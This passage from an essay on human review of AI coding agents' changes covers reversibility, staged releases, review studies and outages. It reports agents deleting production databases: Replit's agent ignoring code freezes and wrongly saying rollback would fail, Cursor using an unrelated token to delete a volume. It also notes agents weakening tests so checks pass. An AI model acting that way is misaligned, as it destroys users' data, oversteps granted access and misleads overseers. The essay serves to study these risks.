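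A revert has to go through testing and deployment like any other change. A rollback is usually faster, because the team has already built and tested the version it restores, but it also removes every other change released with the faulty one. A feature flag, which is a setting the program checks as it runs to decide whether to use new code, can be faster still. Someone can switch it off in seconds without deploying anything, if the programmer put the change behind a flag beforehand and the old code still works.

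Reverts, rollbacks and feature flags only change which code runs from now on. To fix records already in the database, a team has to restore them from a backup or write a program to correct them. If the team restores the whole database, it loses all records made since the backup, good and bad.

*Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a help page from Replit, whose agent builds apps, shows how easily users could confuse undoing a code change with undoing its effects. It promises that users never have to worry about losing their work, and describes checkpoints that save code and data together. But by default, a rollback leaves the database unchanged. Users can choose to include the development database, which is for testing, but they have to restore the production database, which holds the app's real data, by a separate procedure.

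### What stays done

A team can repair an altered record only if the original information still exists. The shop's faulty fix saved "SW1A 1AA" as "SW1A1AA". A short program could restore the space in every such record, because the last part of a British postcode always has three characters. If the fix had cut off those three characters instead, the shop would have to use an older copy of the data or ask its customers.

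Database migrations, which change a database's structure, have the same problem. A migration that adds an empty column is easy to reverse. One that removes a column also deletes its contents, and recreating the column doesn't restore them. A migration can also block a rollback of the program. If a column was renamed for the new version, the old version will look for the old name and fail.

Some effects are outside the firm's own systems. The firm can apologise for an email in a second one, but it can't unsend the first. A refund returns the money, perhaps days later and after the customer has paid an overdraft charge. If a commit puts a password in a public repository, a revert removes it from the current files but leaves it in the history, where anyone can still read it. The owner has to issue a new password, but that doesn't recover anything an intruder has already copied. Publishers of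 a package (code that other programmers install in their programs) can withdraw a bad version, but they can't remove it from machines that already have it.

Suppose the shop sells to France and Germany, and a faulty change saves the wrong currency on 2,000 orders an hour, so that a €50 order is recorded as £50. Nobody notices for six hours. A programmer then reverts the change and deploys the revert within ten minutes. This restores the code, but about 12,000 orders still have the wrong currency.

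A backup can't correct these orders, because a copy from before the fault doesn't contain them and a later copy has them with the wrong currency. The shop has to work out the right currency some other way, perhaps from delivery addresses or from what the web page showed each customer, then refund the difference and correct the invoices. This kind of reconstruction can fail. In *Recover deleted rows from SQLite on Railway Volume*, a support thread at the hosting company Railway, a developer had lost many rows from a ledger of customers' credits. Rebuilding them from the app's purchase records brought back only one row.

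The number of wrong orders is the hourly rate multiplied by the delay before the shop notices. After five minutes there would have been about 170, and after a full day 48,000. Releasing the change to a few customers first would have lowered the rate. Each wrong order also gets harder to fix as time passes. If the shop charges cards when it dispatches the goods, it can correct a five-minute-old order before the customer pays. After six hours, many customers will have paid, and some will have complained to their banks.

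Reversibility therefore depends partly on how soon someone notices the fault, so a team with slow feedback can undo less than its tools would otherwise allow. The data needed for recovery also expires. Neon, which supplies databases for Replit's apps, typically keeps up to seven days of history. If a fault corrupted records and stayed hidden for three months, as long as Microsoft's gateway defect did, that history would no longer include the records as they were before the corruption.

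This is another reason to be cautious about Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of agents' actions looked irreversible. Anyone classifying the currency change when it was merged would probably have called it reversible.

### Agents with access to live systems

In all these examples the agent proposes a change, so there is a commit to revert. Some agents also run commands directly in production. A command that deletes a table takes effect at once, without a diff, a test run or a commit, so recovery depends on whatever copies of the data exist.

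In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with Replit's agent. After nine days, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted a production database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. It had also kept changing code during freezes, despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. The app had no separate development database to protect the real records, and Lemkin had not realised that his tests used the same database. In a post reproduced by NDTV (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" and said the company had started separating development and production databases automatically.

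In the next case, from February 2026, the user was watching the agent, so the outcome is harder to blame on a lack of supervision. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes how Grigorev used Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He managed his servers with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes them according to a file listing what exists. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform started building duplicates of everything.

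Grigorev stopped it, asked the agent to delete the duplicates, and copied the old file across. He didn't notice when the agent started using that file. The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy` as the cleanest way to remove things Terraform had made. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let the agent run it. The old file listed the real servers behind his course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work. Terraform deleted those servers, the database and its automatic backups.

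AWS support found a copy of the database that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The restored table of course answers alone had 1,943,200 rows. His setup had neither a setting to block deletion of the database nor a backup outside Terraform's control. The agent had earlier advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he declined in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

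The third case is the reported loss of PocketOS's database. PocketOS is a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account, and Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS, has confirmed the essentials. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a mismatch in login details while working in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database, which took nine seconds.

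Crane restored a backup that was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of these customers. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane's post appeared before the data was recovered, and accounts based on it alone make the loss sound permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently all of it, and reproduces Crane's message of 27 April saying so. Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, quoted in Global Community Weekly's *AI Agent Deletes Startup’s Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says*, said the recovery took 30 minutes once he was in touch with Crane. He said the support request went unattended for more than 24 hours because an engineer thought a colleague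 was handling it. By Cooper's account, most of the delay came from confusion among staff.

Crane says that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens were available but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token could delete anything in the account. Abdelwahab also confirms that a deletion through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while the same deletion through its programming interface (API) was immediate. Railway's staff already knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explains it to a customer whose volume had disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS's.

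*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes how a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website in July 2026. While repairing the database's structure with Prisma, a tool for managing migrations, the agent ran a command that compares two versions of that structure. The command needs a "shadow database", a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds each time. The agent supplied the address of the live database instead, so Prisma emptied it.

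Prisma wiped the data in all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two of the tables disappeared entirely because the outdated migration files didn't include them. According to the AI Incident Database, the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. A separate scratch database or credentials that didn't allow deletion would have prevented the loss.

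People make the same mistakes. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi describes running the same Prisma command with a production address and losing every table, and doesn't mention an agent. The word "diff" in the command's name suggests that it only reads data, so a person asked to approve it might well have agreed. Grigorev let through a command that was far more obviously destructive. A prompt before each command would probably have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but The Daily WTF, a site about programming blunders, argues that users like the PocketOS team switch such prompts off.

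These four cases can't show how often agents delete data, because they became known for being dramatic. Most of the details also come from the people who suffered the loss. The cases are weak evidence about unreviewed merging, since none of the deletions went through a pull request and a colleague reading diffs would not have seen them. In each case the owner got most or all of the data back, but Grigorev depended on a copy he didn't know existed, and PocketOS on Railway's disaster backups, which Crane evidently didn't know about.

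### What engineering can restore

Engineers reply that reversibility is something a team builds, and that these losses mostly show that teams and suppliers hadn't built it. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) goes further and calls such disasters failures of the tools. He writes for Prisma, which was promoting a redesigned version, but he has a point. As Prisma describes it, the new version has no reset command and no shadow database, so the mistake of July 2026 would be impossible. Adding warnings to one dangerous command at a time is less reliable. On 17 July, Prisma (2026) announced that it had extended its safety checkpoint for AI agents to another command that can lose data. Less than two weeks later, the website was reported wiped through a command that still ran without a prompt.

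Teams usually carry out migrations in stages. To replace a column, a team adds the new one, has the program write to both, copies the old values across, switches the program to read from the new column, and removes the old one some weeks later. Until that last step, the team can go back by having the program read the old column again. Staging requires several deployments instead of one, and the code has to keep the two copies in agreement in the meantime. The final removal is still irreversible, and staging doesn't help if the program writes the same wrong value to both columns, as it would with the currency fault.

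Soft deletion hides data for a time before destroying it, so firms pay to store data they no longer want, and customers who ask for their records to be erased have to wait. It also works only if it covers every way of deleting data. After the PocketOS case, Abdelwahab announced that all deletions on Railway could now be undone for 48 hours. But in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, whoszsubham (2026) describes deleting a live project by mistake from the command line on 18 June. Railway's support staff replied that such deletions were still immediate and permanent. Either the fix didn't yet cover command-line deletions or the support staff were out of date. The developer could rebuild the code from Git but had no backup of the merchants' data. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes another Railway customer who, in July, reattached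 a deleted volume within its grace period and still couldn't read the files.

Separate backups protect against deletion by any route, as long as the credentials that can delete the database can't also delete the backups. Grigorev now keeps copies outside Terraform's control. Every night, a program restores the latest backup into a new database, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and checks that it can read the result. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends a similar drill and calls a backup that nobody has restored "unverified".

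Grigorev pays for the extra storage, and for a support contract that adds about 10% to his AWS bill. A nightly backup also misses any records written after it runs. If the backup runs at 2 a.m. and the deletion comes at 11 p.m., as in his case, up to 21 hours of new records could be lost. Continuous archiving lets a team restore the database to any moment, which avoids most of that loss, but someone still has to work out when the damage began and recover the good records written afterwards.

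A more ambitious approach is to give the agent a copy of the whole environment to work in. Imbue's *Safe Large Refactors with Snapshots*, a guide to one such tool, notes that Git can restore an agent's files but not the state of the machine it was working on. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, has released two open-source systems, StateFork and Waypoint, that let an agent branch a computing environment partway through a task and return to the earlier state. On the podcast Latent Space, Cooper described copies of production that agents can safely change. An agent's mistakes in a realistic copy do little harm. But copies of production contain customers' private data and cost money to run, and they cover only the firm's own systems, so if the copy of the shop has a working connection to its payment company, a test order will charge a real card.

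Restricted credentials prevent the deletion. An agent that can only read the production database can't empty it. But the restriction has to cover everything the agent can reach, including an old token in a forgotten file. It also makes the agent less useful, because somebody else has to do the work that needs wider access. Grigorev has withdrawn all automatic permissions for Terraform. The agent may help produce a plan, but he reads it and runs every command himself. This is below level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the agent no longer carries out even the actions he approves.

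Restricting the agent's credentials protects much less when its code goes through pull requests. The faulty currency change runs with the shop's permissions no matter who wrote it, and those permissions must allow the checkout page to save orders.

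## The size of a change and the reach of its effects

The length of a software change is a poor guide to how many people it can affect. A single wrong line could have caused the shop's currency fault, which corrupted about 12,000 orders in six hours. Software may therefore fit bounded effects, the last of the three classic conditions, less well than it seems to, even though people and agents change it in discrete pieces and a pull request's diff lists every line it touches.

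### Three kinds of limit

A team can limit the size of the diff by capping the lines or files in one pull request. It can limit the blast radius, which is how many users, systems or records a faulty change can affect before someone stops it. It can also limit the agent's authority, which covers the credentials it holds, the parts of the network it can reach, and whether it has any access to production.

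People who argue for dropping approval usually point out that the diff is small. In the inequality for when approval is worthwhile (*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*), the size of the diff mainly affects *p*, *d* and *c*. A short change has fewer places for an error, which lowers *p* and weakens the case for approval. But a reviewer can also read it faster and is more likely to spot an error, which lowers *c*, raises *d* and strengthens the case. The loss from an error, *L*, depends mostly on the blast radius and the agent's authority.

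*AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) gives the example of an agent that makes a program retry failed payments but leaves out the idempotency key, a label that lets the payment company recognise a repeated request. If the first charge succeeds but the company's reply is lost, the program charges the customer again. The diff might be three lines long, and a test of an ordinary payment would pass. Until someone notices, the fault can affect every customer whose payment goes through without the program receiving the reply.

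Limiting the agent's authority wouldn't prevent this, because the retry code runs with the shop's permission to charge cards, just as the faulty currency change ran with the shop's permission to save orders.

### How large agents' changes are

Studies disagree about how the size of agents' changes compares with people's. In AIDev's subset of popular projects, *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* found a median of 90 changed lines for agents and 88 for humans, a difference that was not significant. Agents' changes touched slightly fewer files. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) used merged pull requests from the same dataset and found that human changes were larger and touched more files, though the difference in lines was small. The study summed the lines changed in every commit, so a line rewritten three times counted three times. This may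 have inflated the human totals, because people more often used several commits.

Studies of other projects give different results. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 114,134 pull requests from 391 Java projects, most of them small and young, and finds that changes made with agents were considerably larger than human ones. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) finds an even wider gap in changes to files that describe servers and networks.

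| Source | Changes covered | Median lines, agents | Median lines, humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* | Popular projects in AIDev | 90 | 88 |
| *Testing with Coding Agents* | Java projects | 93 | 52 |
| Barrak and colleagues | Infrastructure files | 247 to 302 | 71 |

The result also depends on the agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests by Claude and Devin changed more lines than human ones, Copilot's changed fewer, and Cursor's did not differ significantly. The figures for Claude Code are particularly uncertain because much of its data may be missing. In a later version of AIDev, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, found that 94.5% of Claude Code's merged pull requests from June and July 2025 had no usable file data, which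 left about 290 that did. They attribute the gap to GitHub's limits on the data it supplies for very large changes. If they are right, the usable data excludes the largest changes.

Medians also don't show the extremes. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports on a random sample of 790 commits by Claude Code, in which the median commit added 70 lines and the mean was 3,743. The largest added 1.6 million lines, more than half of all the lines added in the sample. Such a commit is probably mostly generated files or data, but nobody could review it line by line. Because a low median doesn't rule out very large changes, a team that wants small ones has to enforce a maximum size.

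Limiting the size of each diff also doesn't limit the total amount of change. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) tracked vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models. The median number of lines added per pull request changed little, from 18 to 19 in vLLM and from 26 to 22 in SGLang, while the number of merged pull requests rose about 21-fold in vLLM and 18-fold in SGLang. Both projects also gained contributors, so agents don't explain all of the growth. But if the chance of a serious fault in each change stays the same, the number of serious faults will grow in proportion to the number of changes.

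### Three large outages with small triggers

Three of the best-known outages of recent years began with something small, and none of the companies involved attributed its outage to AI-written code.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. According to the company's root-cause analysis, a version released in February 2024 introduced a type of detection rule with 21 input fields, but the accompanying code supplied only 20 inputs. The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule of that type accepted anything in the last field, so the program never had to read it.

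On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in field 21. The automated validator also assumed there were 21 inputs, so it approved the rule. On customers' machines, the program looked for the missing input, read past the end of the list, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to delete the file from each one by hand.

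CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind, but it sent rule updates to everyone at once. The company treated these updates as data, although they could crash a computer just as new code could.

The AWS outage of October 2025 happened without a new change. It began in DynamoDB, a database service that many of Amazon's other cloud services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through a DNS record, which translates its name into the addresses of working servers. According to Amazon's published account, one program, the planner, regularly writes a new plan listing those addresses. Three others, called enactors, apply the plans independently, so that the service can survive the failure of any one of them.

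On the night of 19 October, one enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main regional address, a second enactor had applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. Relying on its outdated check, the slow enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second enactor then deleted that old plan, which emptied the DNS record. Programs in Amazon's northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB, and the automation could not repair the record because the deletion had left it in an inconsistent state.

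Engineers restored the record by hand, and DynamoDB was back in under three hours. Other services didn't recover until the next afternoon, partly because the system that starts new virtual servers had fallen behind and became overloaded as it tried to catch up. Hall points out that the published cause was a defect in the automation and warns against blaming every outage on a language model. A limit on the size of diffs would not have helped, because the defect was already in the running system.

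Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025. According to its post-mortem, the outage began with a change to the permissions on a database. Every five minutes, a program queried that database for a list of features, the characteristics Cloudflare uses to judge whether a visitor is a bot. The query did not specify which section of the database to search. Under the new permissions it had access to a second section, so it returned duplicate entries.

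The longer list went into a file that Cloudflare copied to machines across its network. The software on those machines had room for 200 features, far more than it normally used. When the file exceeded that number, the software crashed and websites began to show error pages. The engineers were introducing the new permissions gradually, so the file was good or bad depending on which database server answered the query. The network therefore recovered and failed again several times, and staff at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was back to normal after about three hours.

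Cloudflare rolled out the permissions change in stages, but the resulting file reached the whole network within minutes. To limit the damage, the engineers would have had to notice that a database permission could affect every website Cloudflare served, and nothing in their diff indicated this.

Most small changes do no harm, and three famous outages are not evidence to the contrary. They do show that a change isn't safe just because it is small. The damage depended on how widely a system copied the error and whether the programs that received it could handle it.

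These outages are also weak evidence for requiring human approval. A reviewer of CrowdStrike's new rule would have seen that it matched its definition. The companies responded with measures that don't depend on someone approving each change. CrowdStrike added a check on the number of inputs and began sending out rule updates in stages. Amazon switched off the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the defect, and Cloudflare said it would check its own generated files as strictly as files from customers.

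### Infrastructure described in code

Small edits can have especially wide effects in infrastructure as code, the text files from which tools such as Terraform set up servers, networks and permissions. Suppose a firewall rule lets only the shop's own machines connect to its database. If an agent edits one line to replace their address range with 0.0.0.0/0 (every address), anyone on the internet can try to connect. Some other one-line edits change a setting that Terraform can't alter on an existing database, so it deletes the database and creates an empty one.

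Barrak and colleagues examined 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that involved such files. They separated "disclosed" agents, which the pull request identifies, from "silent" ones, which leave traces only in the commits under a developer's name. Silent agents were the larger group and still growing. Two language models labelled what each change did, and people checked samples of the labels.

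By these labels, 14.2% of silent agents' changes gave someone or something wider permissions, compared with 9.5% for disclosed agents and 9.8% for humans. The study couldn't establish that either group of agents really differed from humans. Changes that might destroy stored data were rarer among agents than among humans, but the labels for such changes were less reliable. The figures give no good reason to think that agents' infrastructure changes are more dangerous than people's.

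The type of change made more difference. Among agents' changes that added resources to an existing set-up, 24.1% widened permissions. About a quarter of their migrations and removals might have destroyed stored data. These figures show how often a mistake in that kind of change could be serious. They are not error rates, since widening permissions is often the purpose of a change, as when a new service needs permissions to work.

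Barrak and colleagues suggest delegating changes to existing settings to agents and reserving targeted review for riskier types, such as new infrastructure and removals. They rightly call their criteria exploratory. A type needed targeted review if at least 15% of agents' changes of that type widened permissions or might destroy data, a threshold they chose after seeing the results. Changes to existing settings fell below it, but 7.5% of them might have destroyed data. A company with only one database would probably want a person to review those changes.

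Software can identify many changes with far-reaching effects before they are made. Terraform, for example, can produce a plan that lists what it will create, alter and destroy. A team can let most plans proceed automatically and hold any that would destroy a database or open a network to the public. This check is based on what a change does, regardless of its length. It catches only the effects that someone thought to specify in advance, and it can't determine whether a new permission is broader than the service needs.

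Agents can also edit the files that control testing and release. Soualhi and Suleiman found that about 4.5% of agents' pull requests changed both a program and its deployment infrastructure, which they define to include continuous integration instructions. Depending on the dataset, 43% to 56% of these were merged without outside review. Soualhi and Suleiman warn of circular verification, in which an agent that can change both a program and the process that tests it might make a failing check pass by weakening the check. This could happen unintentionally, for example if the agent removes a slow test to speed up the build.

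One recommended safeguard is to control access by file path. A repository can accept most of an agent's changes automatically and still require a named person to approve any change to the folders that hold the test instructions, server configuration or permissions. This is cruder than scoring each change for risk, but much easier to check. It won't catch the payment retry, because that is in an ordinary program file.

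### Separate changes that fail together

If changes are discrete, a team should be able to judge each one separately. This is harder when several are in progress at once, as they usually are in projects with agents. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) reports that in AIDev's popular projects, 79.4% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another by an agent in the same repository.

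Xu and colleagues selected 747 pairs of such changes and were able to test 716 of them by having Git try to combine the two changes. Git reported a conflict in 48 of the 115 pairs by different agents (41.7%) and in 119 of the 601 pairs by the same agent (19.8%).

The higher conflict rate between different agents may not mean that products from different companies work badly together. In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), the same researchers compared the two kinds of pair in 60 repositories that had both, which reduced the effect of differences between projects. The gap narrowed to 43.3% for mixed pairs against 28.3% for same-agent pairs and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.078). The researchers now decline to claim that mixing agents causes more conflicts. The same-agent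 rate matters more in practice, because these pairs made up 99.5% of all simultaneous pairs. Neither rate shows that agents collide more often than people do, because there were no human pairs for comparison.

In 79 of the 167 conflicts, the two pull requests had not edited any of the same files. They can still conflict because Git compares the two branches with their last shared version. If one agent starts from Monday's code and another from Friday's, the second agent's branch includes everything the team merged in between, and any of those changes can conflict with the first agent's edits. Subramanian and colleagues were able to rebuild 48 of these pairs from a common starting point, and all 48 then merged cleanly. Some of the conflicts may therefore come from one branch being out of date, and that branch might have conflicted with the main version anyway.

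Conflicts of this kind waste time but rarely harm users, because Git stops the merge. It finds them in a median of 0.02 seconds. A pair of changes that merges cleanly and then fails is more dangerous.

Suppose one agent changes the shop's function for calculating delivery costs so that it requires a country, and updates every page that uses the function. Meanwhile, a second agent adds a gift-card page that calls the function without a country. The two agents edit different files and both changes pass their tests, so Git combines them without reporting a conflict. Depending on the programming language, either the combined program won't build, or it builds and the gift-card page fails when a customer opens it.

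The combined program may also run but give the wrong answer, which is worse. If the first agent makes a price function return pence instead of pounds, and the second agent's new page still expects pounds, a £50 order becomes a £5,000 one. Xu and colleagues tested only whether the text of the changes would merge, not whether the combined program worked, so they call their rates a lower bound.

Agents can also do the same job twice. If two agents each add a missing 10% discount in different parts of the checkout, each change is correct alone, but customers get two discounts. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of simultaneous pull requests with nearly identical titles, and 79.6% of them had no file in common, though similar titles don't prove that the tasks were the same.

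Teams use merge queues to catch changes that fail when combined. Approved pull requests wait in line. For each one, the queue builds a temporary version from the main code, that change, and any changes ahead of it, then runs the tests. If the tests fail, the queue removes that change and retests the ones behind it. Each new main version has therefore passed the tests before it is merged. The queue would send back the gift-card page if the program failed to build, but it would stop the £5,000 order only if a test checked the amount charged.

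A merge queue that tests one change at a time can merge at most 144 a day if the tests take ten minutes. Testing ten changes together is faster, but if each has an independent 5% chance of failing, all ten will pass only about 60% of the time. After a failure, the queue has to identify which changes caused it. Some queues test several combinations in parallel, which uses more computing power.

Another option is to prevent agents from working on overlapping changes at the same time. Subramanian and colleagues simulated this using records from 97 repositories. Running agents one at a time removed every file overlap but made the work take 167% longer in the median repository. A program that predicted overlaps and delayed only the changes likely to overlap removed a median of 91.7% of overlaps and added 65% to the time. Both methods delay work to avoid shared files, many of which would have merged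 without trouble.

### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, the team sends perhaps 1% of traffic to the new version, watches for errors, and then raises the share in steps. This limits how many people a fault can reach, but it also makes the fault slower to find.

Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a minute and a new version fails on 1 request in 10,000. After a full release, it fails ten times a minute. In a 1% trial, the new version handles 1,000 requests a minute and fails once every ten minutes on average. If engineers need to see 20 failures to recognise the fault, they wait two minutes after a full release and more than three hours in the trial.

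Customers suffer the same 20 failures in a full release or a trial, but the trial reduces the number that follow. If the engineers take 15 minutes to withdraw the new version, a full release causes another 150 failures in that time and the trial causes one or two.

Some requests also fail for unrelated reasons, which makes a rare fault harder to see. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 fails anyway. In an hour, the trial would have about 60 ordinary failures and 6 new ones. The ordinary number varies by about 8 from hour to hour by chance, so the extra 6 couldn't be distinguished from normal variation. In an hour after a full release, there would be about 6,000 ordinary failures and 600 new ones. Chance variation would be only about 77, so the increase would be obvious. The 1% trial would need 100 hours, or about four days, to provide equally clear evidence.

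Staging works much better for faults that are common and easy to notice. If every request fails, a 1% trial produces 1,000 failures in the first minute. CrowdStrike's faulty rule was close to this, because computers crashed soon after they received it. If the company had first sent the rule to 1% of those computers, it would probably have noticed the crashes within minutes, with about 85,000 computers down instead of 8.5 million.

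Gradual release can miss other faults. Microsoft's gateway fix spread for weeks without trouble because its defect appeared only under an unusual load. A trial version can also affect people outside the trial if it writes to a shared database. Teams can reduce these risks by testing at realistic loads and keeping the trial's data separate, although a separate copy doesn't suit a shop that has to sell from one stock of goods.

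Long trials are also hard to run when changes are frequent. A team that merges 50 changes a day and watches each one for four days has 200 on trial at once. If it releases them in bundles and errors rise, it has to work out which change caused them. If it cuts the trials to an hour, it will catch crashes but miss rare faults like the one in 10,000.

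## What human code review adds and whether a model can replace it

Tests, reverts and staged releases all miss some faults that a person reading the change might catch. In the inequality for when approval is worthwhile (*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*), the reviewer contributes *d*, the share of wrong changes she would stop. But teams also review code for reasons unrelated to catching faults, and a model could be good at finding bugs without serving any of those other purposes.

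### Four jobs in one step

Code review began as a formal inspection meeting in which each person had a set role. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, describe the modern version as much lighter, with a few colleagues reading the diff and commenting when it suits them. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) lists the purposes of review as finding defects, keeping code maintainable and passing on knowledge. Dividing the work slightly differently, into four jobs, helps in deciding whether to drop human approval.

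Human code review finds defects and helps people agree on what to build. When an AI agent fixes a shop's postcode check, a reviewer might notice that the fix also removes the space in the middle of the postcode. She might also point out that the courier's software already checks postcodes, so the shop doesn't need its own check, however well the agent wrote it.

Review also spreads knowledge of the code. When a colleague reviews a person's change, two people can repair it later, but when an agent writes the change, the reviewer may be the only person who has read it. Review also makes someone answerable for the change, because the record shows who approved it.

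The inequality includes only the mistakes that a reviewer stops, and omits how review helps a team understand its code. A team that relied on the inequality alone could correctly conclude that review catches too few bugs to be worth the delay, stop doing it, and find a year later that nobody understands the code for the checkout page.

### Endorsing a change and answering for it

Endorsing a change means judging it good enough to merge, while being accountable for it means having to explain it if it fails, make sure it is repaired, and bear some of the consequences. The same person often does both, but a colleague who clicks "approve" without reading has endorsed a change she may never be held accountable for, and a head of engineering is accountable for thousands of changes he never saw.

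Although a model can approve a code change, it can't be held accountable for it, because a firm can replace a model but can't discipline it or make it pay for a loss. A person can be accountable without approving every change. For example, an online shop could make one engineer the owner of its checkout page and hold her responsible for whatever agents merge there, much as a newspaper's editor answers for articles he hasn't read.

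Holding the owner accountable is fair only if she can set the tests, restrict the agent and stop merges. She will also struggle to repair code at night if she has never seen it. Accountability is therefore a good reason to have an owner who understands the code, but a weaker reason to have her approve each diff. If she approves a change only to put a name on the record, the firm has someone to blame but the change is no safer.

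### What reviewers change in agents' work

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read the records of 717 agent pull requests from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars to find out what reviewers contribute. Of the 364 successful pull requests, 56 (15.4%) had explicit reviewer involvement before merging, 79.1% merged with no visible exchange, and the record was unclear for the rest. In half of the 56, the agent revised its work after a comment, and in the other half the reviewer edited the code directly. The edits mostly dealt with missing tests, continuous integration settings and project conventions, and rarely with what the program did.

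The 15.4% doesn't measure how often review was useful, because a reviewer who studies a diff and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who barely looks at it. The figure also varies widely by product. Reviewers were involved in 29 of 49 Copilot merges but only 1 of 167 Codex merges. Peralta and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the habits of the projects that used each product.

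An older study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025), found more revision. It covered 567 pull requests from Claude Code's first two months, February to April 2025. Projects merged 83.8% of them, and 45.1% of the merged ones were revised before merging, most often to fix bugs. But people's own pull requests were revised nearly as often (41.5%), and some of the revisions may have come from the developer who launched the agent. These figures are mainly of historical interest because the models have improved so much since.

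Rejections show more of code review's second job, agreeing on what to build. Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test, in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as someone else having already made the change, and 33.1% were closed with no visible reason. In a separate sample of 600 rejections, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that about 38% had received no meaningful human attention and 23% were duplicates. Reviewers had called the code incorrect in only 3%.

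Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, looked more closely at 30 pull requests that failed to merge. Disagreement over design was the most common cause (10 cases), and failing checks caused 2. The sample is small and partly hand-picked, but the finding fits Timbs's argument that the hard part is deciding what code should exist.

None of this shows that a team has to wait for a finished diff to make the decision. It could avoid most duplicates, and many design disputes, by agreeing on the task before the agent starts. Early agreement is less pressing in one way when an agent writes the code, because a rejected change wastes less human time, but someone still has to read the change to reject it.

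### Reviewers with twice as much to read

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI probably doesn't account for all of that increase. The paper's main estimate of the gain, based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, was a factor of 1.46.

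The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests, and the quality of their attention also fell.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
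| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout the period, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently could do only a fixed amount of careful reading, and handled the extra reviews by approving them without comment.

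The share of changes that received written human comments almost halved, while merge and revert rates stayed roughly flat. This is some of the better evidence for dropping review. Those comments may not have been preventing many serious faults, or the AI reviewers may have caught faults that people no longer caught.

But both rates are weak measures of quality. A stable merge rate doesn't show that quality held, because the standard for merging may have dropped. The revert rate counts only faults that someone noticed and chose to fix with a revert, so it misses outages, faults that a later change repaired, and code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. The evidence also comes from only one company, and a favourable case, since its developers had no limits on AI spending. The researchers claim only to have found evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

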